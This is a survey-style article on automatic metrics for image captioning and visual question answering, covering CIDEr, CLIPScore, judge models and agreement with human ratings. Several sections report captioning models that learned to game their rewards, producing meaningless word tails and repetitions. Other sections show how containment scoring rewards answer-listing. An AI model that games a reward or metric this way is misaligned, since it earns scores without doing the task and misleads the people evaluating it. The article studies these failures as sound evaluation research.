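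On the Portuguese posts of up to 20 words, the model trained on CIDEr-R scores higher than the one trained on CIDEr-D, even when CIDEr-D is the metric. But all the Portuguese scores are very low, and neither model seems to describe these pictures well. For the aerial photograph, the model trained on CIDEr-R wrote a tidy caption that names the wrong city. No one rated the captions, so the evidence that training on CIDEr-R improves them consists of a few published examples.

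### Visual words with meaningless tails

CLIPScore doesn't use reference captions, so training a model to raise it doesn't push the model to match a reference's length or wording. CLIPScore also barely responds to word order, so this training does little to encourage grammatical sentences.

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* trained one captioning model with several rewards. When the reward was CLIPScore alone, the caption for a picture of parked planes ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The first part of the caption describes the picture fairly well, but the last few words mean nothing.

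This is compatible with the evidence that padding does not raise CLIPScore, because that evidence comes from padding in normal sentences, averaged over many captions. A trained model can search for particular strings that raise the score, and training reinforces them even if they score only slightly higher than the greedy caption.

To repair the grammar, the researchers added a small network that estimates from CLIP's text vector how likely a caption is to be grammatical. They trained it on human captions and on damaged copies in which they had repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words. They adjusted CLIP's text encoder at the same time but left its image encoder unchanged. The new reward is

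2 × CLIPScore + probability that the caption is grammatical

| Reward | CIDEr | METEOR | CLIPScore | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human captions only) | 110.3 | 27.2 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 28.7 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 18.7 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 24.9 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

The grammar reward raised CIDEr by about 60 points but removed roughly two thirds of the gain in CLIPScore. Some of that gain had presumably come from the meaningless strings. The last column shows how often a CLIP model found the right picture from the caption. It did so for 29.5% of human captions, a lower rate than for the garbled ones, so this test does not measure whether a caption is readable. The test also uses the same kind of model as the reward.

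The human comparison used 50 images from outside COCO, with ten people judging each pair of captions. Overall, they preferred the captions trained on CLIPScore and grammar to those trained on CIDEr by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest tied. The gap was largest for background description (53.9% to 25.4%). The overall margin was smaller against the model trained only on human captions (49.0% to 41.8%). CIDEr ranks these three systems in the wrong order, with the one people liked best about 40 points below the next. The researchers did not ask people about the version without the grammar reward, so the result does not support training on CLIPScore alone.

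Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) found the same collapse with a different captioning model in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*. Training on CLIPScore lowered CIDEr to 1.1 and produced an average of 11.2 repeated words per caption. They write that the model appeared to "hack the metric" within a few steps. Training on PAC-Score, a similar metric that uses a version of CLIP refined on cleaner captions, gave better results, but one caption still ended "in the background of the background area area of a country".

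Moratelli and colleagues collected the bad captions that models had written under the CLIPScore and PAC-Score rewards, then retrained CLIP to match each image with its human caption rather than the bad ones. A captioning model trained on the resulting reward reached a CIDEr of 81.4, with 2.6 repeated words per caption. The correct image ranked first for 47.1% of its captions, compared with 25.7% after training on CIDEr.

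The researchers also tried damaging human captions by hand, which gave a CIDEr of only 41.2. Errors that a model finds by exploiting a reward are apparently more useful for repairing that reward than errors that researchers invent. The repair is still incomplete, since the model trained on CIDEr repeated only 1.4 words per caption. The study reports no human ratings, and its retrieval test uses the same version of CLIP as the reward.

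### Rewards for detailed captions

Training on COCO captions produces short descriptions, so recent work often rewards detail directly. The simplest method, described in *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), penalises the end marker during sequence training. The paper reports that this adds detail throughout the caption, not just at the end. It explains that the penalty lowers the probability of every caption likely to end early, which also makes the sentence structures that lead to early endings less likely.

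Other methods use judge models to compute the reward. CapRL, for example, rewards a caption by how well questions about the image can be answered from the caption alone. Many of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several captions for an image and compares each one's reward with the group's average instead of the greedy caption's score. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) also applies GRPO to ordinary captions.

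Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, used GRPO to train a system called PAGER. They first had a language model break long human descriptions into single facts. During training, a judge model checks each fact against the candidate, which earns credit for facts it supports and loses half as much for those it contradicts. Omitted facts cost nothing. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only this coverage, the model began to repeat and reword the most valuable details. A fixed limit on length then made captions of complex images too brief, so they let the limit depend on the image:

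length limit = 512 characters + 100 × number of facts

penalty = 0.05 × log(1 + characters over the limit)

This penalty is weak for captions well over the limit. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.35 for an excess of 1,000 characters, and doubling the excess adds only 0.03. Many captions may not reach the limit, which is about 2,000 characters, or very roughly 400 tokens, for an image with 15 facts.

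Captions did get much longer, as the results for IIW-400 show. The last column, the product of the two before it, is a rough estimate of the number of facts per caption.

| System | Tokens per caption | Facts per 100 tokens | Facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 257 | 5.46 | 14.0 |
| CapRL | 475 | 3.20 | 15.2 |
| PAGER | 412 | 3.43 | 14.1 |

On one test set, PAGER's captions are 60% longer than the original model's but contain about the same number of facts. On the other, DOCCI, they grew from 229 to 423 tokens, while the number of facts, estimated the same way, rose from 12.2 to 14.1. Most of the added text therefore does not state new facts, at least as this measure counts them, though some of it may still be useful because it clarifies a fact or links it to others.

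Five volunteers, recruited from the researchers' friends and acquaintances, ranked captions for 100 images without knowing which system had written them. PAGER received 77.8% of the first-place votes, CapRL 18.2%, and a model trained on long human captions 4.0%. CapRL writes the longest captions, so the volunteers were not simply choosing by length. But they did not see captions from the original model, so their votes cannot show whether the extra 155 tokens were an improvement.

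PAGER's reward treats different parts of a caption separately. Hu and colleagues found that captions often end in vague remarks about the atmosphere, so they penalised such sentences in the last quarter of a caption. They also tested a simpler reward that gave facts more weight the later they appeared, but with it the model replaced some of its filler with false details. The share of final sentences that matched no fact fell from 32.9% to 30.7%, while the share that contradicted the human description rose from 23.5% to 29.1%.

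### A bad measure or only a bad target

Metrics built to compare captions can fail even when no system has trained on them. A high score for a broken caption is a scoring error whoever wrote the caption, and *CIDEr-R* gives an example that involved no training. For a picture of a cow, a dog and some birds, the researchers composed a garbled string that mentions a cat and repeats "on" and "and a dog". CIDEr-D scored this string 201.1 and the accurate caption "A cow and a dog on a street" only 12.5. CIDEr-R scored the string 129.6 and the accurate caption 133.2.

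Such errors matter little while systems write ordinary sentences, so meta-evaluation can miss them. CIDEr-R and CIDEr-D agreed with human judgments about equally well on the PASCAL-50S comparisons. The largest advantage reported for CIDEr-R was 1.2 percentage points, for pairs of machine-written captions with a single reference. Yet training on the two metrics produced visibly different captions. Good agreement with human judgments on existing captions is therefore weak evidence that a metric is safe to train on.

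Some of these failures come from how a metric is used. The broken endings depended largely on whether the CIDEr-D reward scored the end marker, which is up to developers. The repeated words on #PraCegoVer come from a length penalty set for much shorter references. CLIPScore's insensitivity to grammar is a more basic flaw, and fixing it required changing the underlying model.

Researchers often evaluate systems with the same metric they trained them on. This is why the model with broken endings got the higher CIDEr score on the COCO server, even though people did not prefer it. Checking with a similar metric is not enough, since BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L all fell when Guo and colleagues removed the endings. A different kind of metric can make the problem easier to see. When a model's captions collapsed after training on CLIPScore, its CIDEr score fell from 110.3 to 11.2, but the same captions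 scored better than human ones on CLIP-based retrieval.

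## Visual question answering: when extra words cost marks and when they earn them

Four unnecessary words make little difference to the score of a ten-word caption, but they can decide the score of a VQA answer, because the reference is usually a single word. Whether they lower or raise the score depends on the rule for comparing the answer with the reference. The choice of rule matters more now that many vision-language models answer in full sentences.

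### The standard formula

The usual score, as *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016) gives it, counts how many of the ten human answers to a question are identical to the candidate:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave the answer / 3, 1)

One match earns a third of a mark, and three or more earn a full mark. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) sets out a fuller version, which runs the formula ten times, leaving out a different annotator each time, and averages the results. One match then earns 0.3, two earn 0.6, three earn 0.9, and four or more earn the full mark.

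The formula can give full marks to more than one answer when annotators disagree. If six of the ten annotators call the topping on a cake "icing" and four call it "frosting", both answers score 1. An answer worded in a way that none of the ten used scores 0, even if it is a correct answer with one added word. Datasets with a single reference use plain exact match, which gives 1 for an identical string and 0 for anything else.

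### The same sentence under four rules

Other rules give partial or full credit to longer answers. Token F1, common in text question answering, counts the words that the candidate shares with the reference and combines precision P and recall R equally:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Containment only checks whether the reference appears somewhere in the candidate. The table shows how these rules, exact match and BLEU-1 (here just single-word precision) score five possible answers when the reference is "icing".

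| Answer | Exact match | BLEU-1 | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The white substance is icing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| It is not icing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Mayo, ice cream, butter or icing | 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Frosting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second answer is correct, but its score ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the rule. Token F1 ranks it below the third answer, which is false but one word shorter. No rule gives the synonym any credit.

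If a candidate contains all m words of the reference and k extra words, its token F1 is 2m / (2m + k). Four extra words remove two thirds of the score when the reference has one word, but only a sixth when it has ten. Preprocessing can also change scores noticeably when references are short. Some implementations delete articles before comparing, which raises the F1 of "The white substance is icing" against a one-word reference from 0.33 to 0.40.

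Exact match favours answers of the same length as the reference, so it can also penalise an answer for being too short. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports that, in the text datasets HotpotQA and MuSiQue, exact match marks correct answers wrong when the reference begins with a preposition that they leave out.

### Correct answers marked wrong

The sentence about icing comes from *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering* (Awal, Zhang and Agrawal, 2023), which lists correct answers that string matching rejects. Other examples are "A cell phone" for the reference "phone" and "They are surfing on a wave" for "surfing".

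Their remedy is to preprocess the answers before scoring them with the usual formula. Zephyr-7B, a fairly small language model, extracts a short answer from each output, guided by a few examples. The preprocessing also reduces words to their base forms and removes articles, prepositions and punctuation. The table shows how this changed accuracy on A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require common sense as well as the image.

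| Model | Original answers | Reformatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (Flan-T5 XXL) | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| BLIP-2 (OPT 6.7B) | 38.2 | 44.5 |
| Kosmos-2 | 13.7 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA | 0.4 | 50.7 |

LLaVA moves from last place, with almost no marks, to second. BLIP-2 already answers briefly, so it gains much less. The researchers had set the models' decoding to favour short output, but this evidently wasn't enough for LLaVA.

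Reformatting also changed the conclusions about prompting. Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt raised LLaVA's score under plain string matching by 7.9 points and Kosmos-2's by 16.3. After reformatting, the same examples lowered LLaVA's score by 4.8 points and raised Kosmos-2's by only 0.5. The examples had mostly taught the models to be brief, but a developer who relied on the original scores would have concluded that the examples improved the answers.

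With this method, the language model can extract the wrong phrase, and if the VQA model's output mentions several possible answers, the language model may have to choose one for it. Synonyms that no annotator used still score zero.

Token F1 also has trouble with long answers. For that reason, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) graded answers with a judge model instead in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, which tested how well AI agents remember past material. Their tests used text questions, but token F1 is calculated the same way for visual ones.

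String matching does less harm when answers are already short. In *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*, Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues (2024) scored LLaVA's answers on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken and questions asked by blind people. Accuracy on the same answers was 79% by exact match and 87% by a learned measure of whether two answers are equivalent. Exact match rejected "A system restore", although the references included "system restore" and "system restore message". The researchers picked the learned measure's similarity threshold by hand after looking at 20 cases, so the eight-point gap is approximate.

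Verbosity is only one reason for such errors. For *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) collected human judgments of about 22,100 answers from four VQA models. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of five people accepted an answer that scored below 0.5 under the standard formula. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, occurred in only 1.7% of cases, so string matching underrates these models.

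The researchers sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause, sometimes assigning more than one cause to an answer. The most common cause, at 34%, was that the question had several good answers. Differences in detail or wordiness accounted for 28% and synonyms for 21%, so even a perfect method for removing extra words would leave most of these errors.

### How containment rewards extra words

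Containment scoring accepts full-sentence answers, but it does not penalize anything else in the output. If each extra guess has some chance of matching the reference, the best strategy is to name as many candidates as possible. The list "Mayo, ice cream, butter or icing" gets full marks without answering the question. Those four options come from one of Awal and colleagues' prompts, so a model that repeated the options would always pass.

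*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* sensibly uses a version of containment as an upper bound on what string matching can credit. When containment is the main score, it favours whichever system writes more.

Models that reason at length before answering make this worse, because they often consider and reject several possibilities. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models remember long conversations with images, gives this as one reason for not relying on containment. It describes the rule as lenient towards verbose models and says that scores are inflated when a reasoning trace happens to mention the reference. It allowed ordinary models 2,048 tokens and reasoning models 16,384, which leaves eight times as much room for a chance match.

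Their other reason is that the answers come in too many formats, including dates, prices, rankings and refusals. One question asks which of two periods was longer, and the reference is the letter "A". Almost any English sentence contains that letter, so a containment check can accept a wrong answer. For questions that the conversation cannot answer, the reference is a fixed label, so a model that correctly declines in its own words fails the check.

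Ren and colleagues instead base all their accuracy figures on a judge model, which uses the question, the reference and the output to decide whether the answer is correct. To keep very long outputs from distorting the results, they cut off text beyond 6,000 characters and give zero to any response of more than 500 words. The judge's verdicts matched the consensus of three people on 93.6% of 484 answers. It was somewhat too lenient with answers of one to three words, so the researchers had to correct for this.

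### Frequent answers and vague answers

A system can also score well by giving answers that are common across the dataset, whatever their length. *Visual Question Answering* provides the clearest measurement. On the yes-or-no questions of the original COCO-based dataset, most annotators answered "yes" 58% of the time, but a system that always answers "yes", without looking at the image or reading the question, scores 71%.

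The extra 13 points come from the scoring formula. The system gets full marks where most people said "yes". Where most said "no", it still gets 0.33 if one person said "yes" and 0.67 if two did. To reach 71% overall, it must average about 0.31 on the questions where most people said "no", which is roughly the credit for one dissenting annotator per question. In more than 13% of the yes-or-no questions, enough people chose each side that both answers get full marks.

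The same applies to counting. A system that answers "2" to every question beginning with "How many" gets full marks whenever at least three people gave that answer, and partial marks when only one or two did. When Agrawal and colleagues introduced the dataset, they included baselines of this kind, such as giving the most popular answer for each type of question. Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without such a baseline.

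Changing the data can remove much of the advantage. VQA 2.0 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a system that ignores the image should get at most one of them right, though it may pick up stray marks on the other. Awal and colleagues used a stricter rule for a set of yes-or-no questions based on Winoground, a test of word order. Each item has two images and two questions, and a model scores only if it answers all four combinations correctly. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the combinations right but scores zero. Many of the models tended to say "yes", and most scored below the 6.25% expected from random guessing.

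Exact match usually penalises vague answers. In the study by Mañas and colleagues, one model answered "many" when asked how many sheep were in a picture. People accepted such replies, but exact match did not. Of the answers it wrongly rejected, 18% involved a generic reply or a question too broad to answer well. Exact match can also penalise answers for being too specific. If all ten annotators wrote "dog", the correct breed scores zero. Exact match therefore favours the level of detail that annotators happened to choose, much as CIDEr does for captions.

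### Which answer metrics agree with people

Mañas and colleagues proposed LAVE, a metric that replaces string matching with a language model's judgment. LAVE first discards human answers that are less than a quarter as frequent as the most common one. The model then receives the question, the remaining human answers and the candidate, but not the image. After eight worked examples, it writes out its reasoning and gives a rating r from 1 to 3, which is converted to a score of (r − 1)/2.

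Five people judged each candidate answer from the image and question alone. The table shows Spearman correlations with their judgments, multiplied by 100. The first column covers all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the others cover three of them. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words in the candidate answer and the reference answer.

| Metric | All | BLIP-2, ten references | BLIP-2, one reference | Fine-tuned BLIP, ten references |
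|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy | 60.1 | 71.5 | 41.2 | 84.9 |
| METEOR | 58.7 | 64.8 | 48.7 | 83.5 |
| CIDEr | 63.9 | 69.6 | 47.8 | 85.1 |
| BERTScore | 31.5 | 50.6 | 11.7 | 72.1 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 83.6 |

LAVE's advantage is largest when there is only one reference, because a correct answer is then most likely to differ from it. With ten references and a fine-tuned model, the simple formula does slightly better than LAVE. Mañas and colleagues explain that this model was wrong more often, and that string matching is good at rejecting wrong answers. LAVE sometimes accepted uninformative ones, such as "sink" in reply to "What is this kind of sink called?" A judge model can therefore reward a generic answer that exact match would reject.

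LAVE also depends on its prompt. The correlation for one version fell from 66.7 to 59.1 on the development data when the prompt included one worked example instead of eight.

Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine from native speakers for *CUS-QA*. Some questions are text only and others refer to a photograph. Two people judged each model's answers, and the researchers compared several metrics with those judgments. One was chrF, which matches runs of characters instead of words.

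| Metric | Ranking of models, text | Ranking of models, visual | Single answers, text | Single answers, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.733 | 0.667 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.867 | 0.550 | 0.594 | 0.409 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.477 | 0.370 |
| Judge model (LLaMA 3.3 70B) | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.807 |

Libovický and colleagues write that string metrics correlate above 0.85 with human judgment on text questions, but in their table of rank correlations, chrF exceeds that figure and BLEU and ROUGE-L do not. They attribute the generally high correlations to the many names among the answers, since names leave little room for rewording. All three metrics correlate less well with human judgment on visual questions, though the references for those are also mostly short phrases.

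The rankings include only about five models for each kind of question. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of five changes Spearman's coefficient by 0.1, so the judge's perfect 1.000 is less impressive than it looks. The judge has the same advantage on single answers, where there is far more data.

The study's annotators recorded whether an answer was correct and, separately, whether it contained only what the question asked for. String metrics penalise extra words, but there is little sign that this penalty captures what people dislike about irrelevant ones. When answers had to be both correct and relevant, string metrics agreed better with the annotators in ranking models on text questions, with chrF's correlation rising from 0.867 to 0.917. For single answers, however, chrF's correlation fell from 0.594 to 0.567.

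### What current benchmarks use

New benchmarks with open-ended answers increasingly use judge models. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VC-VQA, which has 30,000 questions about fine visual details and related knowledge. Three judge models vote on each answer. All three are also among the models tested, but the majority vote prevents any of them from deciding its own grade alone. Ma and colleagues also checked for answer priors by removing the image. Average accuracy without it was about 5%, while the best model reached 57.1% with the image, so guessing common answers earns few marks on this benchmark.

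*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of questions about long documents, uses a judge that compares the full response with the reference, without access to the document. The old procedure first extracted a short answer from the response. The same system scores higher under the new procedure, especially on lists and free text, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

Judges also make errors, and they may prefer longer answers. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) describes its judge as lenient, with many false positives. In *Causal Memory Policy*, which also deals with text questions, a judge scored the same 50 responses 20 times and gave accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. Depending on the method tested, between 11% and 65% of the responses it marked correct were refusals. Correcting for this reversed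 the ranking of methods on one benchmark. *Causal Memory Policy* therefore reports both exact match and containment and notes where they lead to different conclusions.

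## Agreement with people on short captions

Specially constructed captions can show that a metric has a bias, and meta-evaluation can show how often that bias produces a wrong result on ordinary captions. Most meta-evaluation on captions of COCO length relies on a handful of datasets, and the judges did not answer the same question in all of them.

### Four datasets, four questions

| Dataset | Material | What people judged | Saw the image |
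|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | 5,822 captions | Errors, on a scale from 1 to 4 | yes |
| Composite | 11,985 ratings | Correctness, and separately thoroughness, from 1 to 5 | yes |
| PASCAL-50S | 4,000 pairs of captions | Which caption is more similar to a reference | no |
| THumB | 2,500 captions | Precision and recall, each from 1 to 5 | yes |

New metrics usually have to do well on some of these. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024), for example, uses exactly these four.

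People wrote all the captions in Flickr8k-Expert, and a retrieval system matched them to images. A bad caption in this dataset is therefore usually a good description of a different photograph. The top grade requires only that a caption contain no errors, so "there is a person" qualifies for it with any picture of a person.

The Composite ratings come from Aditya, Yang and colleagues (2015), *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs using Commonsense Reasoning*, who had crowdworkers judge how relevant and how thorough descriptions were. Later studies mostly ignore the thoroughness ratings, and Berger and colleagues came closest to earlier published results when they used the correctness score alone. So on both datasets, a metric can favour generic captions with little loss of agreement with people.

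The PASCAL-50S question suits CIDEr, which measures the same kind of similarity. The machine captions in the pairs come from five systems published between 2010 and 2013.

THumB, the dataset of Kasai and colleagues, is the only one of the four in which leaving out something important directly lowers the score. It covers 500 COCO images, each with one human caption and four from stronger systems. Four of the researchers did all the rating without knowing where a caption came from, and a second rater checked each score. The total score is the average of precision and recall, minus any penalties for language. Raters mentally corrected an error before scoring recall, so calling an otter a dog lowers only precision, whereas SPICE would count it as both a wrong fact and a missing one.

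### The common metrics on equal terms

Correlations from different papers are hard to compare because small choices in the calculation can matter more than the choice of metric. Hessel and colleagues found that SPICE's correlation on Flickr8k-Expert is 44.9 if each caption's three ratings count separately and 52.9 if they are averaged first. On Composite, it rises from 40 to 53 if the references include the caption being scored.

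Berger and colleagues therefore ran all the metrics themselves under the same conditions. The table gives results from the September 2025 version of their survey. The first three columns are correlations multiplied by 100, and the last two show how often the metric gave a higher score to the caption people preferred in a PASCAL-50S pair.

| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | THumB | Two correct human captions | Two machine captions |
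|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 10.4 | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 32.3 | 32.5 | 18.7 | 63.1% | 60.3% |
| METEOR | 41.8 | 39.0 | 18.5 | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 37.5 | 22.4 | 65.6% | 64.9% |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 61.2% | 49.5% |
| CLIPScore | 51.4 | 53.8 | 31.9 | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 55.4 | 40.7 | 64.1% | 72.9% |

(The THumB column uses Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the two columns before it use Kendall's τ. Only figures within a column are comparable.)

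None of these metrics agrees with human judges nearly as well as the judges agree with each other, a correlation that Anderson and colleagues put at 0.73 on Flickr8k-Expert. CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore agree with people more than the five traditional metrics do on all three sets of ratings, and BLEU-4 is last on each. On pairs of machine captions, where random guessing would be right half the time, CIDEr is right about two-thirds of the time and BLEU-4 slightly more than half.

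Berger and colleagues measured 49.5% for SPICE, about the level of chance, while Anderson and colleagues had measured 68.2% on the same kind of pair. Anderson and colleagues counted ties as correct, and Berger and colleagues counted them as wrong. If this explains the whole difference, SPICE tied the captions on about 19% of the pairs, probably often at zero because neither caption shared a fact with the references. It would then have been right on about 61% of the remaining pairs, similar to ROUGE-L.

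Berger and colleagues conclude that the five traditional metrics correlate less well with people's judgments than all the alternatives they tested. Their own results include one small exception on Polaris, a set of 131,020 ratings of captions from ten models, where CIDEr, a traditional metric, reaches 52.1 and CLIPScore 51.5. The Polaris judges rated fluency, relevance and descriptiveness together.

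CLIPScore is also the weakest metric when both PASCAL-50S captions are correct and human-written. Both captions fit the image, and the judges were not looking at it. Hessel and colleagues found a more extreme case in news photographs, where annotators chose which of two machine captions was closer to the published one. Published news captions contain many names that nobody could infer from the image. METEOR matched the annotators' choices on 93% of pairs, BLEU-4 on 91% and CLIPScore on only 65%.

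CLIPScore is far ahead on a different test. Berger and colleagues checked whether each metric scored machine captions higher after people had reworded them to correct mistakes. Across about 4,300 captions, CLIPScore did so for 80.8%, SPICE for 67.6%, METEOR for 66.3%, CIDEr for 54.3% and BLEU-4 for 49.8%. Ties at zero may again partly explain BLEU-4's poor result.

### Human captions ranked below machine captions

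In *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), the organisers of the COCO evaluation server hoped to have people judge the captions, to learn whether new systems were improving or merely overfitting to a metric. People judged captions from 15 systems, along with a set of human captions, in that year's captioning challenge. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, who were joint winners, report the results in *Show and Tell* (2016).

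| Measure | Human captions | Best of the top five systems |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.854 | 0.943 |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.254 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.309 |
| Judges found it at least as good as a human caption | 63.8% | 27.3% |
| Judges took it for a human caption | 67.5% | 32.2% |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.84 | 4.15 |
| Detail (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 2.83 |

These automatic scores use five references per image. With 40 references, the human captions came sixth of 16 on CIDEr, third on METEOR, 11th on ROUGE and 13th on BLEU-4. The judges put the human captions first on every question by a wide margin, so all four metrics ranked some machines above people when the judges had ranked them below.

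Anderson and colleagues correlated each metric with the share of captions that judges found at least as good as a human one. The correlation was 0.05 for BLEU-4, 0.43 for CIDEr, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.88 for SPICE, the only metric that ranked the human captions first. The human captions are so far from the machine captions on this measure that each correlation depends largely on how the metric scores that one entry. The correlations with correctness are much closer together, from 0.58 for BLEU-4 to 0.89 for SPICE.

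Later researchers could not repeat this test exactly because the test-set captions are not public. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) instead used captions of the validation images, which only 12 of the 15 teams had submitted. Hessel and colleagues note that some teams may have used different models for the two sets, and that two of the 12 submissions are identical. They worry most that, with so few systems, a worthless metric can look good by luck. If a metric scores 12 systems at random, its correlation with human judgment averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the best of ten such metrics should reach about 0.46. The simulation by Hessel and colleagues gives 0.91, which seems too high for this set-up. CLIPScore's correlations on this test, 0.59 and 0.63, are not very far above 0.46.

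By 2021, when Kasai and colleagues published THumB, human captions had dropped to 250th place on the COCO leaderboard, which ranks by CIDEr. Some researchers took such results as evidence of superhuman captioning. The ratings do not support this:

| Captions | Precision | Recall | Total | BLEU | CIDEr | SPICE | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 111.5 | 23.7 | 0.791 |
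| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 141.8 | 26.4 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 138.4 | 25.6 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 128.5 | 24.3 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 110.7 | 21.0 | 0.746 |

All four metrics rank the captioning systems in the same order as the raters do, but they misplace the human captions. BLEU ranks them last, while CIDEr scores them less than one point above the weakest system and 30 points below the best. SPICE ranked human captions first in 2015 but ranks them fourth here, possibly in part because it had 40 references per image then and has four here.

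CLIPScore ranks the human captions first, but only 0.007 ahead of VinVL-large. Among the machine captions, a difference of 0.37 in the total rating corresponds to a difference of 0.038 in CLIPScore. At that rate, the human lead of 0.31 over VinVL-large in the total rating would correspond to a CLIPScore lead of about 0.032.

### Why five early systems gave a correlation of 0.98

The paper that introduced CIDEr reports a much more favourable result. Vedantam and colleagues took captions written by five early systems for 100 images and formed every possible pair for each image, 1,000 in all. They counted how often each system's caption won according to people and according to CIDEr. The two sets of win rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.98.

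People and the metric agreed partly because the judges were again choosing the caption more similar to a reference, which is nearly the same thing the metric measures. They also agreed because the systems differed a great deal. One of them, for instance, retrieved existing sentences instead of writing captions.

Suppose a metric's score for a system is the system's true quality plus an error that stays the same however many images one tests, such as a bonus for stock phrases. If quality and error are unrelated, then across many systems

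correlation = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the spread in quality between systems and σ_e the spread in the errors. If quality varies five times as much as the errors, the correlation is 0.98. If both vary equally it is 0.71, and if quality varies half as much it is 0.45. The metric has not changed between these cases. Only the systems have become more alike.

Even among the five early systems, people and CIDEr disagreed on the order of the closest two, which were versions of the same method. Developers mostly compare a new version of a system with the previous one, as in this case. Sometimes people can't separate the two versions either. For example, the ratings of VinVL-large and VinVL-base differ by 0.04, and each has a 90% confidence interval of ±0.04.

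The human captions are a harder case because the details that make a caption better can also lower its score. The correlation can then fall below the value the formula gives, and even become negative.

The same pattern holds for single captions. In the re-test by Berger and colleagues, when one of two human captions in PASCAL-50S belongs to a different image, BLEU-4 picks the right one 92.3% of the time, CIDEr 98.0% and CLIPScore 99.3%. Including these easy pairs in an average over all kinds of pairs makes every metric look better.

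### How much length and genericness explain

The best check on length is a baseline from Hessel and colleagues that uses only the number of words. In their clip-art test it chose the longer caption, and presumably it does the same for PASCAL-50S. When both captions were machine-generated, the baseline agreed with people 49.6% of the time, so length alone was no better than chance there.

That result may depend on the question people were asked. PASCAL-50S includes a second file with 11 judgments per pair instead of 48, which Hessel and colleagues initially used by accident. Those 11 judgments may come from the other question that Vedantam and colleagues asked, about which caption was better for the picture.

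| | Two human captions, 48 judgments | Two human captions, 11 judgments | Two machine captions, 48 judgments | Two machine captions, 11 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 51.7% | 65.4% | 49.6% | 42.3% |
| METEOR | 63.8% | 59.0% | 65.4% | 62.0% |
| CIDEr | 65.1% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 63.7% |
| CLIPScore | 56.5% | 60.3% | 70.4% | 77.3% |

When both captions are correct and written by humans, choosing the longer one matches the 11 judgments better than any metric does, and CIDEr drops almost to chance. For machine captions, people leaned towards the shorter one, so a general preference for length would not explain both results. People may have liked the extra detail in longer human captions and disliked the extra mistakes in longer machine captions.

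Genericness has more support as an explanation, though nobody has measured how much it contributes. On THumB's precision and recall scales, human captions lead VinVL-large by 0.28 and 0.38 points, so about 58% of their combined lead comes from covering more of the important content, which is what recall measures. The reference-based metrics capture little of this recall advantage. CIDEr's correlation is 0.21 with precision and 0.11 with recall, and BLEU's is 0.15 and 0.04. CLIPScore shows the opposite pattern, with 0.17 and 0.28, which fits its tendency to give higher scores to captions that name more of what is visible.

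The 2015 challenge supports the same conclusion, since BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L correlated negatively with rated detail. But the human captions were the most detailed entry and had one of the lowest BLEU-4 scores, so this entry may account for much of the correlation. Tuning on CIDEr also did not make the captions of Vinyals and colleagues more generic. At first, 80% of them were exact copies of training captions, but that share fell to 60% when the researchers chose the search setting with the best CIDEr score.

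Berger and colleagues also manually examined captions on which individual metrics disagreed with people. Often the candidate caption mentioned something in the image that no reference did, such as a blanket, and a reference-based metric scored it lower as a result. They don't report how often this happened.

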